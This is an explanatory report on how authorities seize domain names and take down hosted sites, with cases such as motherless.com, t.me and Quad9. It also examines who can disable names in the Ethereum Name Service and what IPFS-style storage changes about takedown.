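# Decentralized naming and storage against domain seizure and hosting takedown

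## What has to work before anyone can reach a website or an AI agent?

Almost every public website depends on companies its owner does not control. One manages the domain name, another usually stores the files, and a court or ministry can order either to take the site down. Since the mid-2010s, several groups of engineers have built systems that aim to remove this dependence. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) records names on a blockchain, a database with identical copies on many independent computers. The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is a network in which computers fetch files directly from one another. Arweave is a storage network whose users pay once to store a file and expect it to stay there permanently.

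The same systems can also support the public side of an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks for a person or company, with tools such as web requests or payments. An agent that offers a service to strangers needs a public address for the same reasons a website does. How well the newer systems protect either one depends on which intermediaries they replace, and the ordinary web has more intermediaries than most users notice.

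### One page request, step by step

When someone types a name ending in .com into a browser, the browser needs an IP address, the number that networks use to deliver data. It gets the address from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025) describes the lookup as a chain of queries. The browser first queries a recursive resolver, a server usually run by the user's internet provider. The resolver queries a root server for the location of the .com servers, then queries one of those for the location of the name's authoritative server, which returns the IP address. About 21 percent of users worldwide rely on a public resolver, such as Google's or Cloudflare's, instead of their provider's, according to Aaron (2026) in *SAC127*, a presentation on DNS blocking.

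Keeping a domain name working usually depends on three parties. The registrant is the person or company that holds the name, and the registrar is the company that sells it and manages it for the registrant. The registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, as Verisign does for .com, and publishes where the servers for each name are. Not every ending has all three parties. Brazil's registry deals with registrants directly, according to a study of domain suspensions by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2026).

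The lookup uses only the domain name. The browser uses the rest of the web address, the part after the slash that identifies a page or image, only after it has connected to a server. Nobody who runs part of the DNS can therefore block one page without blocking the whole site, so an order aimed at one article can take a whole newspaper offline.

Once the browser has an IP address, it opens an encrypted connection. The server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain cryptographic key belongs to that domain name. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. If the certificate and name do not match, the browser shows a warning. A resolver operator that sends visitors to a different server usually has no valid certificate for the name, and Aaron lists the resulting warnings among the side effects of blocking. Someone who takes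 over the name itself can avoid these warnings by getting a valid certificate, because they now have the control that the certificate authority checks for.

The browser can now request the page. The machine that answers may belong to the host, the company whose servers store the site's files, but it often belongs to a content delivery network (CDN). A CDN keeps temporary copies of the files in many places and answers from a nearby one, fetching the file from the host when it has no copy. The page typically refers to images, scripts or a login service on other servers, and the browser repeats these steps for each of them.

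An administrator setting up a new site will probably rent a server from a cloud company such as Amazon, use a firm such as GoDaddy for DNS, deliver files through a network such as Akamai and get a certificate from Let's Encrypt. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (Trautwein, Raman and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and calls these services "single points of organizational failure". Several of the researchers worked at Protocol Labs, the main backer of IPFS, so they had a reason to emphasize this, but the figures support them. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) cites an earlier measurement in which between 78 and 97 percent of the 100,000 most popular sites relied on an outside company for DNS, certificates or content delivery, with the top three providers serving 50 to 70 percent of the sites surveyed. That measurement used a single vantage point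 in the United States and is several years old, so it is only a rough guide to the scale of the dependence.

### Where a file is, and what it contains

An ordinary web address identifies a page by its location, telling the browser which server to contact and which item to request there. The browser treats whatever the server sends back as the page, so the owner, or anyone who takes over the server or the domain name, can change the page without changing the address. If the server stops answering, the address stops working, even if another machine holds an exact copy of the page.

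A content address names the file itself. IPFS derives it by hashing, a calculation that turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Even a tiny change in the data gives a completely different string. Trautwein and colleagues describe how the software cuts a file into chunks, by default of 256 kilobytes, hashes each one, and combines the results into a single content identifier (CID) for the whole file. Whoever receives the file can repeat the calculation, and if the result matches the CID, the file is the right one and is intact, no matter who sent it. A certificate, by contrast, vouches for the party at the other end of the connection.

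Deleting one copy of a file does not break its IPFS address (CID) as long as another holder still answers requests for it, so anyone trying to suppress the file has to stop every holder from serving it. But adding a file to IPFS does not by itself upload or replicate it, and the address stops working once the last holder goes offline.

Any edit to a page produces a new CID, so the old address doesn't lead to the updated version. To direct readers to the new address, the publisher needs a fixed, memorable name that points to the current version. Whoever controls that pointer controls what readers see. ENS stores the pointer on the Ethereum blockchain, where a name such as example.eth can have a record containing a CID.

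A *blockchain* is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers, which all check new entries against the same rules, so no single operator can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain. When someone sends it an instruction, all those computers run its code and get the same result. It can do only what its code permits, which may include obeying an administrator if its programmers wrote that in. A *wallet key* is a secret number used to produce digital signatures. The network accepts an instruction from an account only if it is signed with that account's key, so anyone who holds the key, including a thief, controls the account.

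### Seizure, removal and disabling access

News stories use "takedown" for events that have little in common technically. It helps to ask whether the order changed the name, a stored copy, or a path between the two.

**Seizure** acts on a website's domain name and leaves its files where they were. *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (2012), published by ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, gives the drafter of an order three options: the name can stop working, lead to an official notice, or lead to a server the authority controls. Aaron would call the first a "suspension" and keep "seizure" for cases where control changes hands. Here "seizure" covers both, since the registrant loses the use of the name either way. In July 2020 the websites of Indian environmental groups vanished in the middle of a campaign. One group suspected a fault in its server,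 but according to ARTICLE 19, the registry for India's country ending had disabled the names.

Losing a domain name can do more harm if someone else takes it over than if it just stops working. When the Belarusian Association of Journalists lost its .by name in 2023, it had to warn its whole network, because email that sources sent to its old addresses might now go to the government.

**Removal** means deleting a copy of a file, so a host can do it but a registry, which never had the file, cannot. Removal is complete only if every copy is deleted, and a CDN may still hold a temporary copy of a page after the host deletes it. Section 512 of the US copyright statute, in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, has separate rules for these cached copies. To keep its protection from damages, a company holding one must act on a complaint only if the original has already been removed or blocked, or a court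 has ordered that.

**Disabling access** blocks one path to a file but leaves its copies in place. A resolver operator can do this by withholding the IP address. A gateway, which is a web server that fetches files from IPFS or Arweave for ordinary browsers, can do it by refusing to serve a particular CID. People who use another path may not notice.

The same statute protects a host that, once it knows of infringing material, acts quickly "to remove, or disable access to," it. The preamble to the EU's Digital Services Act, in the Council of the EU's text, also pairs removal with disabling access. Either action is enough to protect the company from liability. The choice hardly matters to the public when a file has only one copy on one server. It matters a great deal on a network where strangers hold other copies, and a company can comply fully with the law while the file remains available from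 someone else.

### What makes a party compellable

A court or agency order works only if someone can identify the party it addresses, the court or agency can enforce it against that party, and the party is technically able to comply.

The domain system makes registrants fairly easy to identify. Every registrant must supply a name, postal address, email address and phone number, according to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023). Registrars also typically hold billing records that the public cannot see, so they may be able to identify a registrant whose identity is not public. Under US copyright law, a rights holder can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that requires a service provider to disclose what it knows about an alleged infringer's identity. The provider has to disclose only information it already has, so the subpoena will not reveal a name the provider never collected.

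A court's power over a website depends on where the site's service providers are located. The registrar, authoritative servers and host may be in three different countries, as the Internet Society points out, and a court with no power over one of them may have power over another. According to ARTICLE 19, registries are legally required to obey only orders from their own jurisdiction. The .org registry is in the United States, so a foreign court cannot directly enforce an order against it. The registry might still act on the order if the site broke the registry's own terms, for instance by distributing images of child abuse. ARTICLE 19's study also found that many operators comply with suspension requests even when no law requires them to.

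Those who issue orders most often overlook whether the recipient is able to carry them out. Registries told ARTICLE 19 that they were frustrated by requests to block single web addresses, which they have no means of doing. Under the preamble to the Digital Services Act, orders should generally go to the provider with the "technical and operational ability" to act against the specific item, to avoid affecting lawful material around it. On the ordinary web, that ability is divided among providers as follows.

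| Party | What it controls | What it can do under an order |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar or registry | The name | Stop the name working, or pass it to someone else, for every visitor |
| Resolver operator | Lookups by its own users | Withhold or falsify the IP address for those users |
| Certificate authority | The certificate | Revoke it or decline to renew it, so that browsers may warn visitors away |
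| CDN | Temporary copies and delivery | Delete its copies and stop relaying the site |
| Host | Stored files and running programs | Delete the files or shut off the server |

The table omits the registrant, but the law still applies to them. If a court can identify and reach a registrant who holds the password or wallet key, it can order them to make any change that the password or key permits, however the servers are arranged.

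### A hypothetical agent

Take an invented agent called Tern, which checks customs forms for small exporters. Its operator is a small firm, and its customers are partly people and partly other companies' software. Tern's web presence has four parts:

- a name, which customers remember and type;
- a static page, a file that is the same for every visitor and explains what Tern does and charges;
- an agent registration file, a public file in a format that software can read, which describes Tern and lists the addresses at which it can be reached;
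- a live service address, where a running program receives a customs form and sends back corrections.

The page and the registration file are finished before anyone requests them, so each can have a CID and any number of holders. The corrections can't be distributed in advance this way, because a computer produces them only after a customer sends in a form, and that computer is in a particular place and under someone's control.

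This section is about whether people and programs can find and reach Tern, which is a separate question from whether Tern keeps running. In March 2025, Nicaragua's government had independent news sites cut off from their .ni names, but the newsrooms kept publishing from exile. One of them, Confidencial, had already registered a second name under another ending, but readers who tried the old address found no pointer to the new one, and the outlets had to spread word of the block through social media. Similarly, if Tern lost its name, its program could keep running with no new customers able to find it. If the firm's server went down, a page and a registration file on Arweave might go on advertising the service for years after it stopped responding.

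## How do authorities seize a domain or take down a hosted site?

Seizing a domain name mostly means changing its record in a database. The registrar and the registry can both edit that record, but the registry has final control, so a court with power over the registry does not need the owner's cooperation. The host must remove the site's files separately. If neither is possible, an authority may block access to the site within its own country.

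### Status codes, name servers and transfers

Registrars send changes to a registry through a standard called the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP). Each domain name's record carries status codes that control what may happen to the name. Registrars set the codes that begin with "client", and registries set the codes that begin with "server". Server codes take precedence, according to the technology news site BTW Media's summary of ICANN's guide to the codes. Each code in this table has a client version and a server version.

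| Code | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps the name out of the DNS, so lookups fail |
| Update prohibited | Prevents changes to the record, including its name servers |
| Transfer prohibited | Prevents a move to another registrar |
| Delete prohibited | Prevents deletion of the registration |

The simplest way to stop a domain name from working is to place it on hold. When a name has clientHold or serverHold status, the registry leaves it out of the zone, the published list its servers use to answer lookups, so those servers reply that the name does not exist. Resolvers that looked up the name recently may keep returning the old address until their stored copy expires, usually within a day or two. Email to addresses under the name also fails. The site's server keeps running, and anyone with another route to it can still connect.

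To show visitors an official notice, authorities keep the domain name in the zone but replace its authoritative name servers. The new servers answer every query about the name, including queries about where to deliver its email.

A transfer makes someone else the domain's registrant, and it usually comes last. Cloudflare, a CDN and registrar, describes the sequence in its *Transparency Report H2 2025*. On a valid US order, it locks the domain so that nobody can change the registrant's details, then transfers it once the court has made a final decision. Cloudflare transferred five domains this way in the first half of 2025 and none in the second.

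A registrar can take any of these steps for its own customers' names, but Verisign, the .com registry, can make the same changes without the registrar or the owner. A US court can therefore reach a .com name even if its owner lives abroad and uses a foreign registrar. The owner can't avoid this by moving the name to a new registrar, because the transfer prohibition prevents it and the new registrar couldn't clear a server code anyway. Switching to new name servers doesn't help either, because a record can still list working name servers while the hold keeps the registry from publishing them, as BTW Media points out.

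### The motherless.com case

In June 2026 a Texas state court used the registry's power against a company in Luxembourg. A 2023 Texas law requires pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, sued Kick Online Entertainment, which operates motherless.com, in April 2024. Kick never appeared in court, so the judge entered a default judgment and imposed penalties. The US Supreme Court upheld the age-check law in June 2025, as FOX 7 Austin's *Texas court orders porn site to pay $9M bond to unlock domain* (2026) recounts.

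Kick neither paid the penalties nor introduced age checks, according to *Ein Gericht in Texas hat eine .com-Domain weltweit abschalten lassen* in the German industry newsletter Domain Brief. Paxton then asked for a writ of attachment, an order that holds a defendant's property as security for a debt. The district court in Travis County granted it, reasoning in part that the state would probably never collect the money otherwise because Kick was based abroad.

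The attorney general, quoted by BTW Media, says the writ directed Verisign to put the domain name on a "registry lock, hold, or similar status". To get the name back, Kick must post a $9.14 million bond, introduce age checks that meet Texas law and agree to pay the penalties. Verisign's public record for the name, last changed on 18 June, shows a server hold and server prohibitions on deletion, transfer and updates.

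Domain Brief describes a domain name that has been unreachable worldwide since June, although the law it broke applies only to visitors in Texas. The registry for its top-level domain tied the name to the United States. The writ did not address the registrar, a Czech company called Gransy, and the site's host was in the Netherlands at the time.

Paxton announced the order on 1 July, calling it proof that "websites can be stripped of their domain if they ignore the law". His office promised to keep using writs of attachment against domain names wherever the company behind a site is incorporated. McGrady (2026) quotes both statements in *Texas AG 'Locks' Motherless.com Domain Over AV Non-Compliance*, in the adult-industry publication AVN. McGrady said nothing favorable about the site, but thought that letting regulators lock names over age checks had "huge free expression implications".

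The order set off an argument on the mailing list of NANOG, a forum for North American network engineers. Tillery (2026) started it with *New DNS vulnerability*, which called the United States unfit to manage any top-level domain except .us and asked whether anyone had a plan for a more neutral DNS. Several engineers replied that the problem was not technical, and one suggested that somebody could simply set up a new top-level domain outside US jurisdiction. Randy Bush thought the problem was both technical and political. He wrote that control of the DNS is centralised because it is a hierarchy, and that every top-level domain has to be administered in some jurisdiction with faults of its own.

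Another engineer on the list, Bill Herrin, put much of the blame on Kick, because anyone who wants to do business with a US company, even indirectly, has to answer lawsuits in US courts. He argued that if Kick had answered, it would have started by moving the case to a federal court, where Paxton's claim would probably have failed. But Herrin also wanted the law changed so that only a federal court could give orders to the registry for an ending like .com, since it serves the whole world.

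A message in the Levine (2026) thread quotes a related objection that the Texas court interfered with a contract between Verisign and a registrar even though neither was a party to the lawsuit or accused of wrongdoing. Another engineer agreed but blamed the Texas courts for ruling on federal questions and saw no need for a new law.

In November, SIDN, the registry for the Dutch ending .nl, pointed out that under US law a state's courts do not gain power over a company merely because people in the state can open its website. Kick did not appear in court, so the court never decided whether it had that power. SIDN advised owners to register a .nl or .eu name alongside their .com name, according to Domain Brief. SIDN has an interest in selling .nl names, but that doesn't affect its legal point.

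The case's reach is less clear. A trial court's default order binds no other court. Beecher (2026), a regular contributor to the thread, therefore overstated its legal force in fearing that, if it stood as a precedent, an owner could lose a name at a US registry over an alleged breach of any federal, state or local law. But the case does give other attorneys general a method that has worked once, against an unpopular defendant, and Paxton has already said he will use it again.

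### Earlier seizures of .com names

Federal agencies were seizing .com names long before Texas did. Beecher (2026) dated the practice to 2012, possibly with bodog.com in mind, which the gambling company Bodog had registered through a Canadian registrar. In February 2012, federal prosecutors in Maryland charged the company and its Canadian founder with running an illegal gambling business, and Homeland Security agents seized the name by serving a warrant on Verisign. The Texas case involved a state court and an unpaid civil penalty rather than a federal court and criminal charges, but the result for the foreign owner and registrar was much the same.

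The starting date is somewhat earlier than the one Beecher gives. Techdirt's *Homeland Security Working Hard To Make Sure No One Wants To Use* was already criticizing the Department of Homeland Security's campaign against .com and .net names in July 2011.

Seizures have since become much larger. In July 2026, the US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes More than 1,000 Internet Domains Used to Illegally Stream* (2026) reported that agents had seized more than 1,000 names used to stream World Cup matches without permission. They acted in three rounds during the tournament and had seized nearly 400 of the names by the end of June. Around the 2022 World Cup, ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, counted 78 seizures under the same operation name. In 2026, FIFA, which owns the rights, helped identify the names, and agents confirmed that the sites were showing matches before applying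 for a warrant in the Eastern District of Virginia, the federal court district where Verisign has its headquarters.

### Why signed DNS answers do not stop a registry order

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS answers. The operator of each zone signs its records with a private key. The zone above publishes and signs a fingerprint of the matching public key. For example, .com holds the signed fingerprint for example.com's key, and the root holds the one for .com's key. A resolver that has the root's public key can check the whole chain of signatures. If someone alters an answer between the authoritative server and the resolver, the check fails and the resolver discards the answer.

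DNSSEC protects owners against forgers, but the registry is one of the signers. When Verisign puts a name on hold, it publishes a new signed version of the .com zone without that name, so a resolver that checks signatures accepts the reply that the name does not exist. When Verisign replaces the name servers instead, it can publish a new key's fingerprint in place of the old one, or publish none, in which case resolvers treat the name as unsigned. Resolvers that check signatures accept either change. The owner's signatures make no difference, because the registry no longer directs resolvers to the servers that hold them.

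DNSSEC offers limited protection against a resolver that gives false addresses. A user's device could detect the forgery if it checked the signatures itself, but most devices leave that to the resolver. A device that does check can reject the false answer but still has to get the true one from somewhere else.

### Takedown at the host and the delivery network

Unlike a registry, a host can act against one page without affecting the rest of the site. Most of these actions start with a complaint and involve no court. When Cloudflare receives a valid copyright complaint about material on its own storage, it notifies the customer and removes the material or disables access to it. The customer can file a counter-notice, and if it is valid, Cloudflare restores the material.

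Cloudflare received 121,681 copyright reports about hosted content in the second half of 2025, the latest period with published figures. The company or its customers acted on 67,941 of them, and software handled 64,161 of those. Nobody filed a counter-notice in a copyright case. Nearly all the complaints may have been justified, or few customers may think it worth the trouble to object.

Phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, are now a larger category. Cloudflare received 258,592 reports about them, roughly twice as many as in the previous half-year. Software resolved 89 percent, in a median time of less than an hour, so a host can take down a page before its owner has read the notice. Across all types of abuse, reports that needed a person took a median of 154 hours, including the time allowed for the customer to respond.

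Governments sent Cloudflare far fewer demands about hosted content, with four orders in the same half-year, two from Belgium and one each from Britain and Germany. Customers dealt with two of the domains, and Cloudflare blocked another eight only in the country that issued the order. Visitors there see a page with a link to the government's notice, while visitors elsewhere still see the site. Cloudflare may act worldwide if the material also breaks its own hosting rules.

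Police can also seize the server itself. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request* reported that in 2026 Dutch police seized a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian internet provider, at the request of US authorities. When many customers share a server, seizing it can also disrupt those who were not the target.

Most complaints to Cloudflare concern sites that it delivers but does not host. It cannot delete these sites' files, so it generally forwards the complaints to the hosts. Courts and regulators in several countries have still ordered it to block such sites. Its figures for these country-level blocks rose steeply during 2025.

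| Country | Orders and domains, first half of 2025 | Orders and domains, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 7 orders, 662 domains | 1 order, 1,238 domains |
| South Korea | None listed | 1 order, 1,002 domains |
| United Kingdom | 1 order, 13 domains | 7 orders, 457 domains |
| Belgium | 1 order, 80 domains | 6 orders, 94 domains |
| Italy | 3 orders, 33 domains | None listed |
| Total | 12 orders, 788 domains | 15 orders, 2,791 domains |

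The number of orders barely rose, while the number of domains more than tripled. Some of the increase in domains is because Cloudflare counts a domain in the half-year when it acts, even if the order came earlier. The South Korean entry comes from a new law that bars content delivery networks from serving listed sites through equipment in the country.

Cloudflare argues that such orders achieve little, since a blocked site becomes available again as soon as it stops using Cloudflare. It also says many sites have already left by the time it considers a US order to drop them. The company has a commercial interest in having courts target someone else, but the technical argument is sound, because a site that loses one delivery network can usually find another.

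### Blocking at resolvers

Blocking a domain name at a resolver, unlike seizing it, leaves the owner in control of the name and affects only that resolver's users. Authorities use it when they can reach neither the registry nor the host. During the 2026 World Cup, while the United States was seizing names, Colombia blocked 1,140 streaming sites, Brazil 309 and the Dominican Republic 256, according to the Department of Justice.

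A block is harder to confine to one country when the resolver serves the whole world. Cloudflare treats a government request to block a site through its public resolver as a request to block it everywhere, and goes to court or looks for another way to comply. Sometimes it has instead used its content delivery network to block the site for visitors in the country concerned.

In a similar dispute, a Paris court ordered Quad9, a free resolver run by a Swiss foundation, on 21 October 2026 to stop answering French users' queries for certain names. The broadcaster beIN Sports had brought the case over pirated streams of women's tennis. The foundation announced in *Ce n’est qu’un au revoir, la France* that it would withdraw Quad9 from France on 24 November. The court had set a penalty of €1,000 a day, far below the €580,000 that beIN had sought. But Quad9 also faced about 20 other French cases,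 according to Van der Sar's *DNS Resolver Quad9 Will Leave France After Court Orders Piracy Blocking Penalty*.

Quad9 withdrew from France on the planned date, ten days after the order to block tennis streams had expired on 14 November with the end of the season. Van der Sar found in *Quad9 Exits France as Expired Piracy Order Lingers at Google and ISPs* that most other operators, but not all, had lifted their blocks by then. French users lost a service that also protects them from malicious sites.

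### Sites return under other names

A registry hold cuts off a domain for visitors in every country within a couple of days, which no other measure here can do. It also gives the authority something to bargain with. Texas has cut off motherless.com this way, but has not so far obtained the penalties or age checks it sued for. The domain was still down in the second half of November, five months after the writ, and the bond was apparently unpaid.

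Owners who expect a seizure keep a second name ready. Bodog had moved its American customers to a name under .lv, Latvia's country ending, a few months before the government took bodog.com. The file-sharing site The Pirate Bay went through half a dozen country endings in 2013 as one registry after another became unsafe. US agents carried out three rounds of seizures during the 2026 World Cup, which suggests that new streaming names kept appearing, though the government has not reported how many of the names seized later replaced ones it had already taken. The total of 1,000 seized names also does not measure how many viewers found another stream.

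A seizure does more harm the more the owner relies on the name. A pirate streaming site can easily switch names, because its viewers search for a new link before every match. An established business has customers who remember its address, years of links to it, and email accounts that depend on it. BTW Media says a seizure may also disrupt password resets, software updates and the addresses that other companies' programs connect to, among other things. For Tern, the invented customs agent of the previous section, a hold on one .com name could cut off its page, its service address and the mailbox it would need to contest the order.

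### Lawful owners caught by broad or secret orders

The strongest case for naming systems without a registry comes from domain owners who had not been accused of anything. On 13 July 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on First VPN Service, which it accused of selling anonymity to ransomware gangs, and published a list of the service's web addresses. Three were ordinary domain names that a Europol-led police operation had already taken down in May. The list also included a t.me link to the service's channel on Telegram, a messaging app that uses the t.me domain for all its short links.

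The registry for .me, Montenegro's country-code domain, could not disable an individual link, so it put the whole of t.me on serverHold that evening, which broke short links used by about a billion people. Murphy (2026), in *Cybercrime link as t.me gets taken down*, explains that the local company in charge of .me is mostly a partnership between two American firms, GoDaddy and Identity Digital, and that Identity Digital makes the changes to .me records. The US government could therefore reach t.me even though the name belonged to a Dubai company and was registered under Montenegro's domain.

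The registry apparently did not contact Telegram before suspending the domain, according to a report cited in Meduza's *U.S. Treasury sanctions on a VPN service knocked out Telegram's short-link domain* (2026). Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, asked publicly on X why the links had failed. Telegram deleted the channels, and the registry restored the domain about 19 hours after suspending it, according to TechRadar's *US sanctions on rogue VPN accidentally break Telegram's short links worldwide*. The suspension had little effect on the VPN service in the meantime, because people could still open its channel through Telegram's app or its older domain, telegram.me.

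In February 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security seized mooo.com in an operation against child abuse material. About 84,000 unrelated sites used its subdomains, and for a few days their visitors saw a government notice about child pornography.

Blocking an IP address causes the same kind of damage, since thousands of sites on a content delivery network may share it. TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Tells U.S. Govt That Foreign Site Blocking Efforts Are Digital Trade* describes Cloudflare's complaint to the US trade authorities about broad IP address blocks in Spain and about Italy's automated anti-piracy system, which reportedly blocked tens of thousands of legitimate sites. Cloudflare was lobbying against rules that cost it money, so its figure for Italy warrants some caution.

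Choosing a domain ending outside the United States only exchanges one government for another, as David Conrad observed in the thread quoted by Beecher. In *Digital Autonomy Also Involves Your Domain Name*, the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht likewise advises clients to treat an ending as a choice of legal system. Some of the alternatives are worse. In December 2025 Russia's communications regulator took several .ru names without a court order, including the Russian-language address of The Moscow Times, an independent newspaper (The Moscow Times, 2025). The paper moved its Russian service to an address under its .com name, where a registry under American law is safer for a newspaper in its position. It reaches readers inside Russia through mirror sites and a Telegram channel.

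Secrecy makes a mistaken order harder to correct. In November 2010, US agents seized dajaz1.com, a hip-hop blog that the record industry accused of infringement. Its owner said that people working for the labels had sent him the songs. The government had a deadline for filing a case to keep the name. A court extended that deadline several times under seal, so the owner's lawyer could not read or oppose the extensions. Prosecutors returned the name in December 2011 without filing the case.

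## Who can take away or disable an ENS name?

Contracts on Ethereum record who owns each .eth name, and no registry company, like Verisign for .com, can edit an entry to satisfy a court. To change the entry, an authority needs the owner's key or cooperation. But a name can be disabled without changing its entry. The people who govern ENS can alter the software that applications use for lookups, and most users read the blockchain through a company's servers. Records for many ENS names are also stored outside Ethereum, where a single operator controls them.

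### How ENS stores a name

ENS borrows its vocabulary from the domain name system but applies it to programs. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethereum Name Service*, an early large study of the system, describe three kinds of contract:

- The **registry contract** lists each name's owner and its resolver.
- A **registrar contract** owns an ending such as .eth and issues the names beneath it under fixed rules, such as payment of a yearly fee.
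- A **resolver contract** stores a name's records, for example a payment address or the location of a website.

To look up an ENS name, the user's software queries the registry contract to find which resolver the name uses, then queries that resolver for the record.

The registry contract identifies each name by a 32-byte hash called a namehash, so every name takes up the same space however long it is. The calculation starts from the ending and adds one label at a time. Let H be Keccak-256, Ethereum's hash function, and let ‖ mean joining two strings of bytes end to end:

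```
namehash(empty name) = 32 zero bytes
namehash(label.rest) = H( namehash(rest) ‖ H(label) )
```

For example.eth this gives:

```
n0 = 32 zero bytes
n1 = H( n0 ‖ H("eth") )        the namehash of eth
n2 = H( n1 ‖ H("example") )    the namehash of example.eth
```

Each step needs only the parent's hash and one new label. When someone tries to create shop.example.eth, the contract checks that the sender owns n2, then combines n2 with H("shop") to get the new name's hash. The hashes do little to hide names, because anyone can hash a list of likely names and look for matches.

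To point a name at a website, the owner saves a content hash record in the resolver. The record holds a code for the storage network and an address on that network, such as an IPFS CID. Changing it takes a signed transaction and a fee. Dries Buytaert, who created the website software Drupal, writes in *Two years later* that he paid $4.08 for one change to dries.eth in 2024 and $6.88 for another. The old values stay in the blockchain's history, so anyone can see what a name pointed to before.

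### Renewal and expiry

An owner can lose a .eth name simply by not paying for it. The long-standing price is $5 a year for a name of five or more characters, $160 for four characters and $640 for three, according to ENS DAO's *ENSv2 Pricing*, which proposed raising the lowest price to $8. ENS DAO is the group of token holders that governs ENS. (DAO stands for decentralized autonomous organization, a group whose votes can trigger contracts directly.)

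Anyone can renew an ENS name, even one they don't own. Supporters of a jailed publisher could therefore keep the publisher's name registered for years without gaining control of it. An owner who expects trouble can also pay for decades in advance.

An owner who misses the deadline can still renew during a grace period, which lasts 90 days under the original contracts and 28 days under ENSv2, their replacement. In ENSv2 the name stops working during the grace period, and renewal restores it. ENS adds 62 days to every existing name when it moves the name to ENSv2, so that owners don't lose time to renew. A name with 100 days left gets 162, and its 28-day grace period ends on day 190, when the old 90-day one would have ended.

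Under the original contracts, an expired name could keep sending visitors to its old website until someone registered it again. ENS's *Migration* describes a contract called the Graveyard that lets anyone clear these leftover records. It works only on names that owners have moved to ENSv2 and names whose grace period has ended, so nobody can use it against a current name.

### The key holder, the parent name and the resolver

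Whoever holds a name's key can sell the name, change its records or point it at a different resolver. If a thief transfers the name, no registrar can reverse the transfer. Some owners leave the key with an exchange or another company, and an authority can then order that company to use it.

An owner can also give up control on purpose. In a forum thread about ENSv2, *ENS Labs development proposal*, one participant described registering names for decades and transferring them to an address for which nobody has a key. The former owner can no longer change such a name, even under a court order, but nobody can fix a broken record or replace the page with a newer version either.

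The owner of a parent name usually controls the names beneath it. If a company issues shop.example.eth to a customer, it can later delete the name or give it to someone else, unless it has permanently given up that power through an option in ENS's contracts. Under the original contracts, the company must remove its customers' names one at a time. ENSv2 lets each name have its own registry contract for the names beneath it, and the parent's owner can replace them all at once by switching to another registry contract. ENS presents this as a convenience for groups that issue names to their members, but a court could also order the parent's owner to use it.

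The parent of example.eth is .eth, which belongs to the registrar contract. That contract's code prevents anyone from registering a name that already has an owner, so even a registration program that the DAO has approved can't give example.eth to somebody else before it expires.

The resolver's code determines what a name lookup returns. Most names in the original system share one Public Resolver, which accepts changes from a name's owner and from accounts the owner has approved. A custom resolver may also let its programmer change records. ENSv2 typically gives each account its own resolver, where the owner can let an employee update the website record but not the payment address. An owner who distrusts a resolver can switch to another, unless the owner has permanently locked that setting.

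### What the ENS organisation can change

Neither ENS Labs, the company that develops the software, nor the ENS Foundation, the project's legal entity, is supposed to control the contracts. According to ENS DAO, only token holders control upgrades, prices and the root. A proposal must pass a vote and then a waiting period, so it takes at least nine days to take effect.

The root contract assigns endings. A small group of well-known people in the Ethereum community held its keys at first, but the DAO has since taken over. The DAO can create or replace any ending in ENS except .eth, which is locked and "cannot be modified by the DAO or anyone else", as ENS founder Nick Johnson (nick.eth) wrote in *Revoke root controller role from legacy ENS multisig*.

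The DAO also decides which programs may register and renew .eth names. It can't use that power to take a name from its current owner, but it could block renewals and let names expire. Participants in the forum thread disagreed over how serious this is. One stressed that anyone can renew any name. The participant with the abandoned keys correctly answered that only existing registrations are free of the DAO's permission, since the DAO controls the programs through which people renew. This makes it worthwhile to pay in advance, because a name with ten years left is protected from changes to the renewal rules for that long.

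Since 2026, the Security Council has been able to act faster than the DAO. The council is a handful of people who share control of one account, and its original job was to cancel harmful proposals before they took effect. In *Enable Root and Registrar Security Controllers*, nick.eth argued that nine days was too long to leave a security hole open. The DAO agreed and gave the council two emergency powers. It can disable an ending by taking ownership of it and clearing its resolver, and it can disable a program that registers .eth names.

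Neither switch takes a .eth name from its owner. The lock prevents the first from affecting .eth, and the second only stops registrations or renewals made through the disabled program. But the council could, for example, stop .com names from working inside ENS. The new powers also have no end date. A supporter of the plan noted in the forum thread *Enable Root and Registrar Security Controllers* that anyone could have revoked the council's older power after two years, while removing the new ones takes a full vote.

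According to ENS DAO, a July 2026 ballot for a new council described the council's authority as cancelling proposals, "nothing more". That description conflicts with the emergency switches. In practice, the contracts allow whoever controls the account that holds the switches to use them until the DAO takes them away.

ENSv2 is a bigger change because it moves the starting point of a lookup. The lock on .eth protects an entry in the original registry contract, but up-to-date applications start at a new contract, the Universal Resolver, which ENS describes as an upgradable proxy owned by the DAO. A proxy keeps a fixed address but passes every query to other code, which its owner can replace. The DAO could therefore vote to make example.eth fail, or lead to a different site, in every application that relies on the Universal Resolver, without changing the name owner's entry.

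ENS describes its new system as free of "interference from centralized third-parties". That is fair if it means no single company should be able to act alone, but it understates the DAO's power. There is no sign that the DAO has ever used this power against a particular name, and a public vote would give the owner some days' warning. Programmers could also write software that reads the original contracts directly, but few ordinary users would know they needed it.

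The DAO's vote on activating ENSv2 was due to close on 25 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ENS DAO Weighs .eth Upgrade That Would Halt New Registrations* (2026). By December, ENS was listing the new contracts' addresses on Ethereum's main network, although developers can deploy contracts before the DAO switches .eth to them. Owners have no deadline for moving their names, and any they don't move keep working and can still be renewed.

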